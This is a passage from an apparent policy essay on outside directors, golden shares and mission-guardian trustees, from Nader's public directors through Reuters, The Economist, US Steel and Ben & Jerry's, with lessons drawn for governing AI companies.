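In the 1970s American reformers proposed public directors for large companies in general. They argued that regulators learned of harm too late and that someone with the right to ask questions inside the company might prevent it. In 1970 a group of lawyers backed by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader asked General Motors' shareholders to add three public-interest directors. The proposal won less than 3% of the vote.

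In *Taming the Giant Corporation* (1976), Nader, Mark Green and Joel Seligman proposed boards of nine full-time outside directors with their own staff. Each director would oversee one subject, such as employee welfare, consumer protection or compliance with the law, but shareholders would elect all nine, so the board would still answer to investors.

In *Where the Law Ends* (1975), the legal scholar Christopher Stone proposed that a federal body nominate "general public directors" to the boards of the largest companies. They would spend about half their time on the job, have an office and staff at the company, check that it obeyed the law and make sure that bad news reached the board. Stone also proposed "special public directors", whom a court could appoint when a company kept breaking the law or its industry posed a particular danger. A special director at a chemical company, for example,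 might be a toxicologist with authority to inspect its testing.

Critics doubted that anybody could represent "the public", which has no common view on whether a factory should close or prices should rise. They worried that government appointees might owe their seats to political favours, and that if each director spoke for an interest, the board might become a place for bargaining while managers took the real decisions elsewhere. They also asked why a government that knew what it wanted from companies did not simply legislate. Stone's best answer was that insiders often know about a danger years before lawmakers do. This is a good argument for inspectors with access to the company, but they would not necessarily need a vote on the board.

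Congress enacted neither plan. Settlements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) came closest. In 1974 the toy maker Mattel, accused of publishing false accounts, agreed to fill most of its board with outsiders acceptable to the SEC.

### Britain's trials and the 2018 code

British Steel, nationalised in 1967, put employees on its divisional boards from 1968. The chairman appointed them from union nominees, and the boards only advised the divisions' managers. Peter Brannen and colleagues, in *The Worker Directors* (1976), found that the employee directors had little effect on decisions.

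A government committee under the historian Alan Bullock recommended a much stronger system in January 1977. In companies with at least 2,000 employees, shareholders and employees would have equal numbers of directors, and the two sides would jointly choose a smaller third group. On a 13-member board split five, five and three, a proposal would need seven votes, so either side would need two members of the third group to pass or block it. Unions, rather than the whole workforce, would select the employee directors. Employers fought the plan, the committee's business members dissented, and the unions disagreed among themselves. The Labour government lost power in 1979 without enacting any of the plan.

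The Post Office did try a similar board for two years from January 1978, with seven managers, seven union nominees and a smaller group of independents. The new Conservative government let the trial lapse. Eric Batstone and colleagues concluded in *Unions on the Board* (1983) that the union nominees had changed little. Two years is a short time to judge a board, but having as many seats as management had not given the unions much influence.

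Theresa May revived the idea in 2016, promising to put workers on boards as she became prime minister, but she soon dropped the plan to make it compulsory. The 2018 UK Corporate Governance Code instead offers listed companies a choice of a director from the workforce, a formal workforce advisory panel, or an existing non-executive director with responsibility for engaging with staff. A company that chooses none of these must explain what it does instead and why it thinks that is effective.

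Very few companies chose to appoint a worker to the board. In a 2019 survey by a group of public pension funds, 73% of companies had opted for a designated non-executive and 5% said they would appoint an employee (Employment Buddy, *Companies failing to bring workers to the board*, 2019). A later review for the Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the code, found only one workforce director among the FTSE 350 companies it examined (HSF Kramer, *Corporate governance FRC report on workforce engagement*, 2021). The Trades Union Congress complained that no FTSE 100 company had appointed one (Board Agenda, *FTSE 100 rejects idea of employee director to boost worker engagement*, 2021). The Institute of Directors replied that the method matters less than whether the board hears the workforce's views. But Board Agenda also reported a survey with 280 responses in which about a third of companies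 used none of the three options, and it was unclear how boards passed information back to workers.

The High Pay Centre (2022), a think tank, judged the reforms' impact "positive but limited". An advisory panel or designated director may improve communication, but neither gives employees a vote, and the company chooses the designated director.

### Faults that recur

Many of these directors had no clear instructions about what to do when their duties conflicted. Fraser said representing workers also meant representing shareholders, but he could not do both during a wage dispute. United handled this conflict better by excluding employee directors from decisions on union contracts while letting them vote on almost everything else.

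Part-time directors also depended on managers for information. Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, asked the airline TWA in 1972 to give its outside directors their own staff, and resigned from the board when it refused. Stone and Nader both included staff for directors in their plans. Fannie Mae's board shows why such staff might matter, although directors who have them must still be willing to challenge the chairman.

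A lone director or a small group is easy to isolate. General Motors appointed the civil rights leader Leon Sullivan to its board in 1971, after the campaign for public directors. At that year's annual meeting he was the only director to support a proposal that the company leave South Africa, which shareholders overwhelmingly rejected. At the British Post Office, managers tended to settle their differences before meetings and take a common position in front of the union nominees.

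It is harder to decide how closely a director should be tied to the group that appointed them. Frederick Dubinsky sat on UAL's board while leading the pilots' union at United. When the company needed wage concessions in 2001, he said he did not think any employee intended "to pay for the right to come to work", according to The Moscow Times' *Tough Job Ahead for New Chief at United*. British Steel, by contrast, at first required its worker directors to give up their union posts. This cut them off from the people they were supposed to speak for, and the company dropped the rule in the early 1970s.

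## Vetoes and directors held by governments

A golden share is a share with little or no economic value that carries special powers, usually vetoes. Governments have mostly used them to keep some control over companies they were selling. Some governments also choose or approve directors at companies they never owned, such as foreign-owned defence contractors.

### Britain's special shares

The term dates from the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government sold many state companies but wanted to keep a say in how some of them were run, according to Fortune (2025). By the end of 1987 the government held what it called special shares in twelve companies, including British Telecom, British Gas and Rolls-Royce.

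Jaguar's articles of association barred anyone from holding more than 15% of the car maker's shares. The government's share gave ministers a single power, to veto any change to that limit until the end of 1990. A minister told Parliament that this protected Jaguar from unwelcome takeover bids "in its formative years" (Hansard, the official record of debates, 1986).

In October 1989, when several larger car makers were interested in Jaguar, the trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, gave up the veto 14 months early. He said uncertainty about how he would use it was distorting the bidding. Opposition MPs wanted him to trade it for promises on jobs and research. Ridley replied that the share carrying the veto had never given the government control over plants, research or new models, and that it would be wrong to use it that way (Hansard (1989)). Ford bought the company soon afterwards.

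Another minister had made a similar trade the year before. In 1982, Britoil, a Glasgow oil company, had issued the government a special share with no expiry date. The share let the government outvote all other shareholders combined if a bidder offered to buy, or gained control of, more than half of Britoil's shares. BP bid anyway, and by February 1988 it owned about 80% of Britoil.

The chancellor, Nigel Lawson, then agreed not to use the share as long as BP kept several promises. BP agreed to spend at least £300 million a year on North Sea exploration by 1990, to run its British oil production from Glasgow, and not to reduce the number of employees in Glasgow and Aberdeen as a result of the takeover. It also agreed to choose Britoil's chairman and most of its non-executive directors jointly with the government. Lawson told MPs that if BP broke these promises, the government could still use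 the share to replace the whole board (Hansard (1988)).

Ministers gave up the Britoil share in July 1990, saying that BP had kept every promise. Frank Dobson, the opposition's energy spokesman, objected that a parliamentary committee had recommended keeping the share for the time being and was not convinced that BP had acted in the spirit of its promises on Scottish jobs (Hansard (1990)). The government had created the share to keep Britoil independent, but instead obtained about two years of commitments on investment and employment. Ministers alone decided whether BP had met them.

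Many other special shares had no end date. A list from January 1995 names 30 companies, and the special shares in only 14 of them had an end date. The Treasury said it was "not possible to define in advance" when ministers would use their rights (Hansard (1995)). In 1999 it still held 14 special shares, according to The Independent.

### The European Union's test

The vagueness that ministers found convenient became a legal problem. EU law prohibits restrictions on the movement of capital between member states, and in the late 1990s the European Commission began suing governments over their special rights in privatised companies. The European Court of Justice held that such rights are restrictions, because they can discourage investors in other countries from buying shares. A government can justify them only if they meet all of these conditions:

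- They apply equally to domestic investors and those from other member states.
- They protect public security or another overriding public interest. The government's own financial interests do not count.
- They are suited to that purpose and go no further than it requires.
- They rest on objective criteria that the company can know in advance.
- Anyone affected can challenge the government's decision in court.

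In 2002, the European Court of Justice ruled against France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. The share required a minister's approval before any investor's holding passed a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company. The minister could also oppose the sale of four important subsidiaries. The court accepted that France had a legitimate interest in securing oil supplies during a crisis. But the decree did not specify when the minister would refuse, so investors could not predict the minister's decisions and courts would have had no criteria for reviewing them.

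Belgium won on the same day in the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Belgium* (2002), which concerned its golden shares in a pipeline company and a gas distributor, Distrigaz. If either company wanted to sell or mortgage strategic assets such as pipelines, or change their use, it had to notify the energy minister, who had 21 days to object. The minister could also appoint two non-voting directors. If they thought a board decision conflicted with national energy policy, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it. Their request suspended the decision, which became final if the minister did not annul it within eight working days.

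The court approved of this arrangement because the companies did not need permission in advance. The minister had to take the initiative, meet short deadlines, give formal reasons and defend them in court if challenged. The power also covered only a narrow set of decisions. But Belgium had told the Commission in 1998 that it had never used these rights, so the court approved a design that had not been tested in a real dispute.

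The European Court of Justice ruled against Spain and Britain in 2003. Spain had required prior government approval for mergers, break-ups and certain asset sales at several privatised companies, including a bank and a tobacco company. The court saw no public-service reason for controlling those two, and it held that the system's ten-year limit did not excuse its other faults (*The Court Finds Against the Spanish and United Kingdom Rules*, 2003).

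In Britain's case, the government held a share in the airport operator BAA that let ministers veto the sale of an airport or the winding up of the company. It argued that BAA's articles of association were a matter of private company law, and it offered no public-interest defence. The court rejected the argument, so a government could not escape the test by writing its veto into a company's own rules. Breaking Travel News' *UK Government Gives Up BAA Stake* reported that Britain would surrender the share. The Netherlands lost a similar case in 2006 over its shares in the telephone company KPN and the postal company TPG.

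### The US Steel share

These rulings do not apply in the United States, where golden shares were almost unknown until 2025. Japan's Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to buy U.S. Steel, but President Biden blocked the purchase on national security grounds. In June 2025 President Trump allowed it on condition that both companies sign and comply with a national security agreement. Nippon Steel paid about $14.9 billion, and the government received one class G preferred share, which carries no financial stake.

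The share gives the government the right to appoint and remove one director. It also gives it a veto over a list of decisions, which Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, and MarketBeat have summarised. Without consent, U.S. Steel cannot:

- reduce the investment it promised, which is $10.8 billion by the end of 2028
- change its name or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh
- reincorporate abroad
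- move production or jobs out of the country
- buy competing businesses in the United States
- close certain plants or leave them idle
- take certain decisions on trade, labour and foreign supplies.

US Steel's charter requires written consent from Donald Trump, or someone he designates, while he is president. After that, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments rather than to the next president. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'* argues that, for this reason, it is not a traditional golden share.

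In a letter dated 20 November 2025, five months after the purchase closed, Trump designated William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the veto and appointed David Shapiro as the government's director. Shapiro was also a Commerce Department official, according to AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U.S. Steel Golden Share Agreement* (2025). The companies had announced that the government would choose an "independent" director, but a serving official is independent only of Nippon Steel, not of the government.

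Trump and U.S. Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, disagree about whether the veto has been used. Trump claimed in 2025 to have vetoed the closure of the company's plant in Granite City, Illinois. Burritt denied this in January 2026, according to CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*. He said the company had recently restarted a blast furnace there because demand had risen, though he acknowledged that it would need approval to close a plant. In April he said the share had not changed the company's strategy, according to Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026).

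In June 2026, however, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the golden share had affected U.S. Steel "a little bit" in its first year. He indicated that the government had not needed to use it formally, and described its approach as "noses in, fingers out". But he said that when U.S. Steel considers cuts, officials talk to its managers about ways to grow instead (CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*).

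These accounts can be reconciled. Managers who expect a refusal have little reason to make a formal request, so the government can influence a decision without issuing a veto. Burritt could then truthfully deny that Trump had vetoed anything at Granite City, even if Trump had influenced the outcome. Burritt also had good reason to play down the government's influence, and Trump had reason to exaggerate it.

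The United Steelworkers union has no say over the share, although the share covers matters such as plant closures and jobs. When the union's contracts came up for renewal in 2026, the security agreement complicated talks at U.S. Steel and its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026). On 19 November U.S. Steel announced a tentative four-year agreement covering about 11,200 employees.

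### Security directors at defence contractors

The US government has much longer experience with directors at foreign-owned companies that do classified work. Before such a company can hold a security clearance, the government must be satisfied that the foreign owner cannot get access to classified information or interfere with classified contracts. The federal rule, 32 CFR part 117, provides several ways to prevent this, and the two main ones for a company under foreign control are the special security agreement and the proxy agreement.

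| | Special security agreement | Proxy agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Government-approved members | Three outside directors | Three proxy holders |
| Owner's directors | One or two | None |
| Who elects the rest of the board | The owner | The proxy holders |
| Access to classified work | Limited for the most sensitive categories | No special limits |

Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner keeps a direct say in running the business. BAE Systems, a British defence company in which Britain still holds a golden share, runs its American subsidiary under such an agreement. The outside directors must be American citizens with security clearances and no previous connection with the company or its owner. They vote on ordinary business like the other directors, but they must also keep classified information and export-controlled technology away from the owner. ISI Defense, a consultancy,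 attributes their friction with the rest of the board to this second duty.

Under a proxy agreement, the owner gives up much more control. The proxy holders cast its votes and manage the company independently of the owner. The owner still receives the profits and can usually keep a veto over a few fundamental decisions, such as selling the company, merging it or filing for bankruptcy. The owner therefore holds the kind of veto that a golden share usually gives to an outsider.

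Both arrangements require a permanent government security committee of the board. According to the U.S. Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments*, under a special security agreement the committee consists of the outside directors and the company officers on the board who have clearances, and excludes the owner's representatives. The company's security officer advises the committee and works under its authority, and the committee's chair must agree to that officer's appointment. This gives the outside directors expert help inside the company, of the kind TWA refused to give Arthur Goldberg.

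The chair sends the government's security agency a compliance report each year, and agency officials meet the committee at least annually. If the company breaks the agreement, the agency can suspend the company's clearance, which would cut off new classified work. This is a strong incentive to comply if the government is an important customer. A suspension would do less harm to an AI company that earned nearly all its money from businesses and consumers.

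### China's 1% stakes

Chinese authorities use small shareholdings to get board seats at internet companies. The stakes are known as special management shares and are usually 1% of a subsidiary that holds important Chinese licences. In 2020 a company owned by a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, bought 1% of a subsidiary of the social network Weibo. Weibo told investors that the buyer could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future financing.

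One director out of three cannot block a decision, so the power over content comes from the separate veto and from the shareholder's backers, who also regulate the company.

In 2021 state-owned investors bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which operates the video app Douyin, and appointed Wu Shugang, a government official, as one of its three directors. ByteDance has said that the arrangement was made to meet Chinese licensing requirements and does not affect TikTok, its app for other countries. State investors later took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary. There is little public evidence of what these directors do, partly because the regulator can already order a company to remove content without going through its board.

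### Proposed stakes in AI companies

The Trump administration has bought stakes in several technology and mining companies since 2025, mostly without asking for control. It bought nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, without a board seat. The government can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its chip-manufacturing business. In the rare-earth producer MP Materials, the Pentagon took an effective 15% stake and a ten-year right to buy more shares at a fixed price, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*.

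OpenAI has proposed something similar for AI developers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea with Trump in 2025, and in early July 2026 the Financial Times reported that he had suggested a 5% government stake in OpenAI. In *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, Avcioglu (2026) calculated from the report that the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation. Under the proposal, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would hand over 5% stakes too. A public fund would hold the shares, perhaps on the model of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a dividend from oil revenue.

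Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* reported that the talks were then at a very early stage and that any deal would need approval from Congress. None of the other companies had said it would take part. In June, Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* had reported that Anthropic was not involved in discussions about giving the government shares.

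Altman's proposal would share the financial gains from AI without giving the government any board seats. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for the public to own 50% of the leading AI companies and to have positions on their boards (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*). With half the votes, the government could block any shareholder resolution that needed a majority, while a 5% holding with ordinary votes could block almost nothing.

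The government has also shown that it can stop a release without owning any shares. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its Mythos and Fable models to comply with an export-control directive, and restored them after officials said the company had resolved their concerns. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. In an executive order that month, the government asked developers to submit their most powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. State attorneys general have set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring. A golden share could make such a veto permanent and tie it to defined decisions, but any case for one has to account for the considerable power regulators already have.

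### Do state vetoes serve political ends?

Critics of state vetoes fear that a government will ask for one in the name of safety or security and use it for political advantage. Some evidence supports them. The government's share in Britoil was meant to protect the company's independence, but the government used it to secure Scottish jobs. The veto over U.S. Steel's name and headquarters obviously appeals to voters in Pennsylvania but has little to do with the supply of steel. Mario Monti, the European commissioner who challenged golden shares in the late 1990s, suspected France of planning to use its Elf share to keep British and American companies out of a takeover battle.

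The power can also be awkward for the politician who holds it. Two months before the midterm elections, Noah (2026) argued in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections* that the share had put Trump in a difficult position. A president who can personally forbid a plant closure will find it hard to avoid blame when a plant closes.

Clear cases of governments formally abusing a golden share are harder to find, mainly because formal refusals are rare. Governments more often influence companies by bargaining or talking with them. Lutnick said that when a problem comes up, Burritt can settle it by calling him or the president. The Belgian safeguards of deadlines, written reasons and judicial review constrain a minister who objects officially, but they would do little about informal influence, because a company that changes its plans after a call has no decision to challenge. A duty to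 publish every contact between the share's holder and the company about a reserved decision would help, though it would be difficult to enforce.

A government may also fail to use a veto when it should, which may matter just as much for AI. Ridley gave up Jaguar's protection against a takeover because he thought one would be good for the company, and a government that wants fast growth or an advantage over China may likewise approve a release that its own experts consider dangerous. Owning shares would give it another reason to approve. Trump has boasted about how much the Intel stake has gained in value, and a government with $42.6 billion invested in OpenAI would lose money if it delayed a profitable model.

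The defence contractors' directors are less exposed to these pressures because they are private citizens with a narrow task, and their committee reports to a specialist agency rather than to a politician. But their task is to protect secrets, and the government that approves them wants those secrets kept. A safety director at an AI company might instead have to oppose a release that the government wanted.

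## Trustees and special shares that protect a company's purpose

Some companies have given a veto to private trustees rather than to a government. These trustees are mission guardians, people or bodies whose task is to protect a company's stated purpose, such as independent journalism or fair trade with coffee growers. Newspapers and news agencies have used them the longest, mostly because journalists feared what a new owner might do.

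### The Reuters Founders Share

In 1941 the newspaper groups that owned the Reuters news agency agreed on principles to keep it honest and independent. One was that Reuters must never pass into the hands of "any one interest, group or faction". When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, its owners created a separate company to defend the principles and gave it a single Founders Share. The directors of that company, who call themselves trustees, could limit every other shareholder to a 15% stake and veto certain changes to Reuters' constitution.

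According to the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2018), the share gains extra votes when someone the trustees have not approved acquires 15% or more of the voting shares, or when someone acquires, or tries to acquire, control by reaching 30%. If a media group bought 32% without approval and proposed a new board, the trustees would have enough votes to defeat the proposal, alone or together with shareholders they had approved. They could also pass a resolution of their own, which an ordinary veto holder cannot do. Anthropic's Class T share, by contrast, carries the power to elect directors whether or not there is a hostile buyer.

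There are 14 to 18 trustees, most of whom used to hold senior positions in politics, diplomacy, media and business. A nomination committee proposes new trustees and the existing ones appoint them. The committee includes five trustees, two judges of the European Court of Human Rights, and representatives of the British, Australian and New Zealand press associations. Two representatives of the Thomson Reuters board also sit on it, so the company can influence the choice of trustees but cannot appoint them itself.

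The Reuters trustees say they defeated several attacks on the company's independence after 1984 by refusing to relax the 15% limit. They do not name the attackers, so the claim is hard to check.

The trustees faced their hardest test in 2007, when the Canadian information group Thomson offered to buy Reuters. The deal would give Woodbridge, the Thomson family's investment company, a majority of the combined company, which the 1941 principle ruled out. The trustees could have refused, but they agreed because they believed the family's assurances and thought the merger would make Reuters financially secure. In return, Woodbridge promised to vote its shares in support of the principles and not to transfer them to anyone who had not made the same promise, unless the trustees consented. If its stake fell to 35% or below, the Founders Share would regain its earlier rights.

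Woodbridge and its associates now own about 70.6% of Thomson Reuters, according to an ownership filing. Other shareholders together own less than 30%, so none of them can reach the higher trigger unless the family sells. The trustees rely mainly on a contract to constrain the family. Under it, they check how Woodbridge plans to vote on each shareholder resolution and can require it to vote consistently with the principles.

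The trustees bargained again in 2018, when Thomson Reuters sold 55% of its financial data business to funds managed by Blackstone, an investment firm. They supported the sale in exchange for a new right to veto any sale of the news business or other material deal involving it. The data business also signed a 30-year contract to buy Reuters news, and Thomson Reuters needs the trustees' consent for changes that would reduce the annual fee. Thomson Reuters must let the trustees consult its board before it appoints or removes the editor-in-chief, but they cannot veto the decision.

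### The Economist's trustees

Four trustees of *The Economist* hold shares that pay no dividend and carry no ordinary vote. The company needs their consent to appoint its chairman or the editor, and shareholders need it to transfer the special "A" and "B" shares, which carry a say in choosing directors. A separate rule limits any shareholder, or group acting together, to 20% of the votes. The limit applies even to Exor, the Agnelli family's investment company, which owns 43.4% of the group, according to The Irish Times' *Canadian billionaire Stephen Smith buys 27% stake in The Economist* (2026).

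Lynn Forester de Rothschild put her family's 26.9% stake in The Economist up for sale in 2025, after arguing without success for higher profit margins and larger dividends. Some media companies looked at it, including the German publisher Axel Springer. *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable* (Tani, 2026) reports that they got the impression the family and the paper wanted a passive buyer who would please the trustees. Stephen Smith, a Canadian mortgage billionaire, eventually bought the stake. His purchase needed the approval of the trustees and the board, according to Scottish Financial Review's *Canadian billionaire buys 27% stake in The Economist* (2026). The sale closed on 23 April 2026, according to Smith's law firm, Slaughter and May (2026).

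As with the U.S. Steel share, the veto probably had most of its effect before anyone asked for consent, by discouraging buyers who wanted to change the paper. The asking price may also have discouraged some of them.

The trustees will also have to approve the next editor. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the current editor, has agreed to stay longer than the customary ten years. Two people close to the situation told Tani that she had always meant to offer the trustees several strong candidates.

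### Editors who resigned

When Rupert Murdoch bought *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* in 1981, he accepted a system that seemed stricter. The papers' holding company already had independent national directors, and Murdoch agreed to add more, bringing the total to six. Times Newspapers (1981) announced that he would need the agreement of a majority of them to appoint or remove either editor or to sell either paper.

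These promises also had legal force. The Leveson Inquiry's *Media Policy*, part of the public inquiry's report on the British press, describes how the government made its consent to the purchase conditional on them. The company wrote the terms on editorial independence into its articles of association and could not change them without a minister's consent. Anyone who knowingly took part in a breach risked up to two years in prison.

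Harold Evans, the first editor of *The Times* under this system, lasted a year. Time's *Evans is out in London* reported in 1982 that Murdoch had forced him out, though technically he had resigned. Opposition MPs called this constructive dismissal, which means pressuring an employee so much that they have no real choice but to resign. John Biffen, the trade secretary who had approved the purchase, replied that no condition had been broken, because Evans could have taken his case to the independent directors and "chose not to use" that mechanism (Hansard, 1982).

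In 2011 the six directors, Bagnall, Eccles and colleagues, described their job to the inquiry in *Witness Statement*. They compared their presence to a nuclear weapon because it deterred interference, and said it also reassured the editors. But they conceded that an owner with strong views was unlikely to nominate an editor who disagreed with him, and that he could remove an editor by means other than dismissal. No editor had ever used the right to appeal to the directors.

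James Harding, a later editor of *The Times*, also left under pressure. He resigned in December 2012 and, according to Press Gazette, made clear that he had been told Murdoch wanted somebody else. This time the directors used their veto. They rejected the company's choices for the two papers, John Witherow and Martin Ivens, because they suspected a plan to merge the titles. The two men worked as acting editors for nine months. The directors then confirmed them after receiving new written assurances that the papers would stay separate, according to InPublishing's *Times and Sunday Times Editors confirmed*. The company was already obliged to keep them separate.

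Murdoch told a House of Lords committee in 2007 that "the law" prevented him from instructing the two editors. He later said that politicians who wanted his opinions need only read the editorials in *The Sun*, which had no such directors. In *Application by News Corp UK and Ireland Limited to release the Undertakings* (2021), Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, took these statements as some evidence that the directors had constrained him, but added that nobody could know how he would have behaved without them.

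By then the company wanted to end the arrangement, which it said put the papers at a disadvantage against competitors. Writing for the independent directors in *Letters from Editors and INDs*, Likierman told the government that the undertakings were "no longer relevant" and that promises in the editors' contracts would protect independence best. According to the UK government's *Notice of release from undertakings* (2022), the government received no objections to its provisional decision and released the company in February 2022. The directors left soon afterwards. In its application, the company had proposed a smaller committee to settle disputes. The committee would normally have no say in appointing or dismissing editors, and Ofcom pointed out that nothing would stop the company from dissolving it.

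Murdoch's News Corporation made a similar bargain in the United States. The Bancroft family agreed in 2007 to sell it Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, on condition that it set up a special committee to protect the journalists. The committee's powers rested on a contract, as those of Ben & Jerry's independent board do. The contract that News Corporation made was generous:

- The company could not appoint or remove the *Journal*'s managing editor or editorial page editor, or the managing editor of Dow Jones Newswires, without the approval of the five-member committee. The same applied to a cut in pay or duties severe enough to force one of them out.
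- Each member received $100,000 a year. The company also had to pay for lawyers and investigators and open its records.
- The committee could publish its findings in the *Journal* and ask a court to order the company to comply.
- Changes to its powers needed the consent of both the company and 80% of the members, which means four of the five.

The company kept the final word on budgets.

The committee failed its first test within months. In April 2008 the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned after less than a year in the job. Its members found out on 21 April, when Murdoch telephoned each of them, according to CJR's *WSJ committee Must Prove Its Mettle* (2008). They complained that telling them "after the fact" broke the letter and spirit of the agreement, but decided there was no practical way to "unresign" him. Brauchli said he had not thought he needed to report a voluntary resignation.

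Brauchli's departure may not have been very voluntary. CJR wrote that he left in return for compensation after his job was "neutered". The contract covered that kind of pressure, and the committee could have hired investigators to look into it, but Brauchli had reported no problems when the committee met in February. In May the committee approved his successor, Robert Thomson, whom Murdoch had earlier made the paper's publisher. Talking Biz News reported that it later won amendments that require timely notice of potential changes, and its approval before any step that might lead to an editor's removal.

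Evans, Harding and Brauchli all resigned, so the vetoes over dismissal were never used. An editor who has lost the owner's confidence may prefer to leave quietly with a payment than to fight in public and then work for the same owner for years. A veto over dismissing the head of safety at an AI company would have the same weakness. The veto would be harder to avoid if every departure counted as a reserved decision, so that the company could not agree severance terms until the guardian had spoken privately with the person leaving.

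### Steward-owned and fair-trade companies

A newer group of companies uses guardians mainly to prevent a sale. Under steward ownership, the votes stay with people who run the company or work in it, and those people cannot sell them for a profit. The Purpose Foundation, a non-profit that promotes the idea, holds a small share in many of these companies, usually with 1% of the votes. It can veto a sale of the company or changes to the clauses that keep the votes separate from the profits, but it has no say over budgets, products or managers.

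Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that spends its profits on tree planting and other climate projects, adopted these terms in 2018. Its stewards hold 99% of the votes and the foundation holds 1%. The stewards cannot sell their shares at a profit or take dividends, and when they leave they must pass the votes to others in the company.

The foundation can block a change to Ecosia's articles only because the articles specifically require its consent. Its one per cent would not normally be enough, because German law requires three-quarters of the votes cast to change a limited company's articles, and Ecosia's stewards have far more than that. The other shareholders generally cannot remove a special right like this without its holder's agreement.

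Cafédirect, a British fair-trade coffee company, has a guardian share. Oxfam and three fair-trade organisations founded the company in 1991, and when it sold shares to the public in 2004, a separate company representing the founders and the growers took the share. Cafédirect cannot change the fair-trade principles in its articles without that company's consent. The guardians therefore include some of the people the purpose is supposed to benefit, unlike the trustees at Reuters or *The Economist*.

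Neither kind of share has often been tested in open conflict. Founders who give a foundation a veto over selling the company usually don't want to sell it. The veto will be seriously tested when their successors receive a very large offer or the company runs short of money.

### Which features mattered

| Guardian | Legal form | Veto over a sale or new owner? | Veto over the editor? |
|---|---|---|---|
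| Reuters trustees | Share in the charter, plus contracts | Yes | No, consultation only |
| *Economist* trustees | Shares in the articles | Yes | Yes |
| *Times* directors (1981–2022) | Articles, plus government conditions | Yes | Yes |
| Dow Jones committee | Contract | No | Yes |

The vetoes over ownership seem to have held better than the vetoes over editors. A buyer of shares needs the guardian's consent to complete the purchase, and a large sale is hard to hide, but an owner can make an editor's job unbearable without asking anyone. *The Times* offers a small comparison, since the owner and the directors were the same in both cases. In 1982 an opposition MP reminded Biffen that Murdoch had transferred the titles in breach of his undertakings and had been made to reverse the transfer. Evans left as editor three weeks later, and nobody ever reversed his departure.

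Writing a guardian's role into the charter was not enough to make the guardian effective. The articles and criminal law both protected the *Times* directors' powers, yet the directors could not keep Evans as editor. Legal form probably matters more for whether the guardian survives. Thomson had to negotiate with the Reuters trustees because the Founders Share could block its deal, whereas the committee that Murdoch's company proposed for *The Times* in 2021 would last only as long as the company wanted it. The *Times* directors' powers could also be ended with a minister's consent, and the directors made this easier by supporting it.

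The effect of a veto's breadth is harder to judge. The Purpose Foundation's veto is the narrowest, but it has hardly been tested. The Dow Jones committee's veto was also narrow, and the company bypassed it on the first attempt.

The Dow Jones committee had the most explicit promise of money for advisers, but the money did not help because nobody told the committee anything in time.

All these newspaper guardian bodies had some protection against an owner filling them with allies. If the *Times* directors and the chairman could not agree on a new director within four months, the directors' nominee joined automatically. At Dow Jones the committee chose its own new members, and the company had ten business days to object and could not refuse unreasonably. The Reuters trustees choose their own chairman, and most recently promoted one of their fellow directors, Stephen Toope (Thomson Reuters Founders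 Share Company, 2026). Such rules keep the owner out, but they also leave the guardians answerable to nobody else. For example, journalists and readers had no vote on whether the *Times* directors should give up their powers. None of the disputes described here depended on how a guardian's successors were chosen, so the cases cannot show which method is best.

These cases also cannot show whether the design or the owner made the difference. Both bodies that failed to protect an editor faced Murdoch, who was known for taking a close interest in his newspapers. Since 2008 the Reuters trustees have dealt with the Thomson family, which said it already shared their principles, and *The Economist* has no controlling shareholder. The Dow Jones contract might have worked well enough with the Thomsons, and the Reuters Founders Share might not have protected an editor from Murdoch either.

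## Ben & Jerry's independent board

The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's had an independent board under the same owner for 25 years. The board and the owner settled their disagreements in private for two decades, but since 2022 they have fought in court. Their contracts and filings show which rights each side held and what happened when it tried to use them.

### What the 2000 agreement gave each side

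Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to campaign for progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, which attracted buyers. In April 2000 Unilever, a consumer goods group, agreed to buy the company for $43.60 a share, or $326 million (Clark, 2000, *Unilever's Ben & Jerry's Buyout Keeps Activism Intact*). As part of the deal, Unilever accepted a board it would not control.

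*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the terms in the merger agreement, a shareholders' agreement and the company's new articles. The board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, one of them with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine and elected their own colleagues, successors and chair. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to.

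Vermont law lets the shareholders of a closely held company limit its board's powers as they see fit. Unilever, Ben & Jerry's only shareholder, kept every power it did not expressly give up.

| Matter | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Finance, operations and anything not listed | Unilever, through the chief executive |
| Choice of chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two board members in good faith |
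| Annual business plan | Unilever and the chief executive, after trying in good faith to agree it with the board |
| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" |
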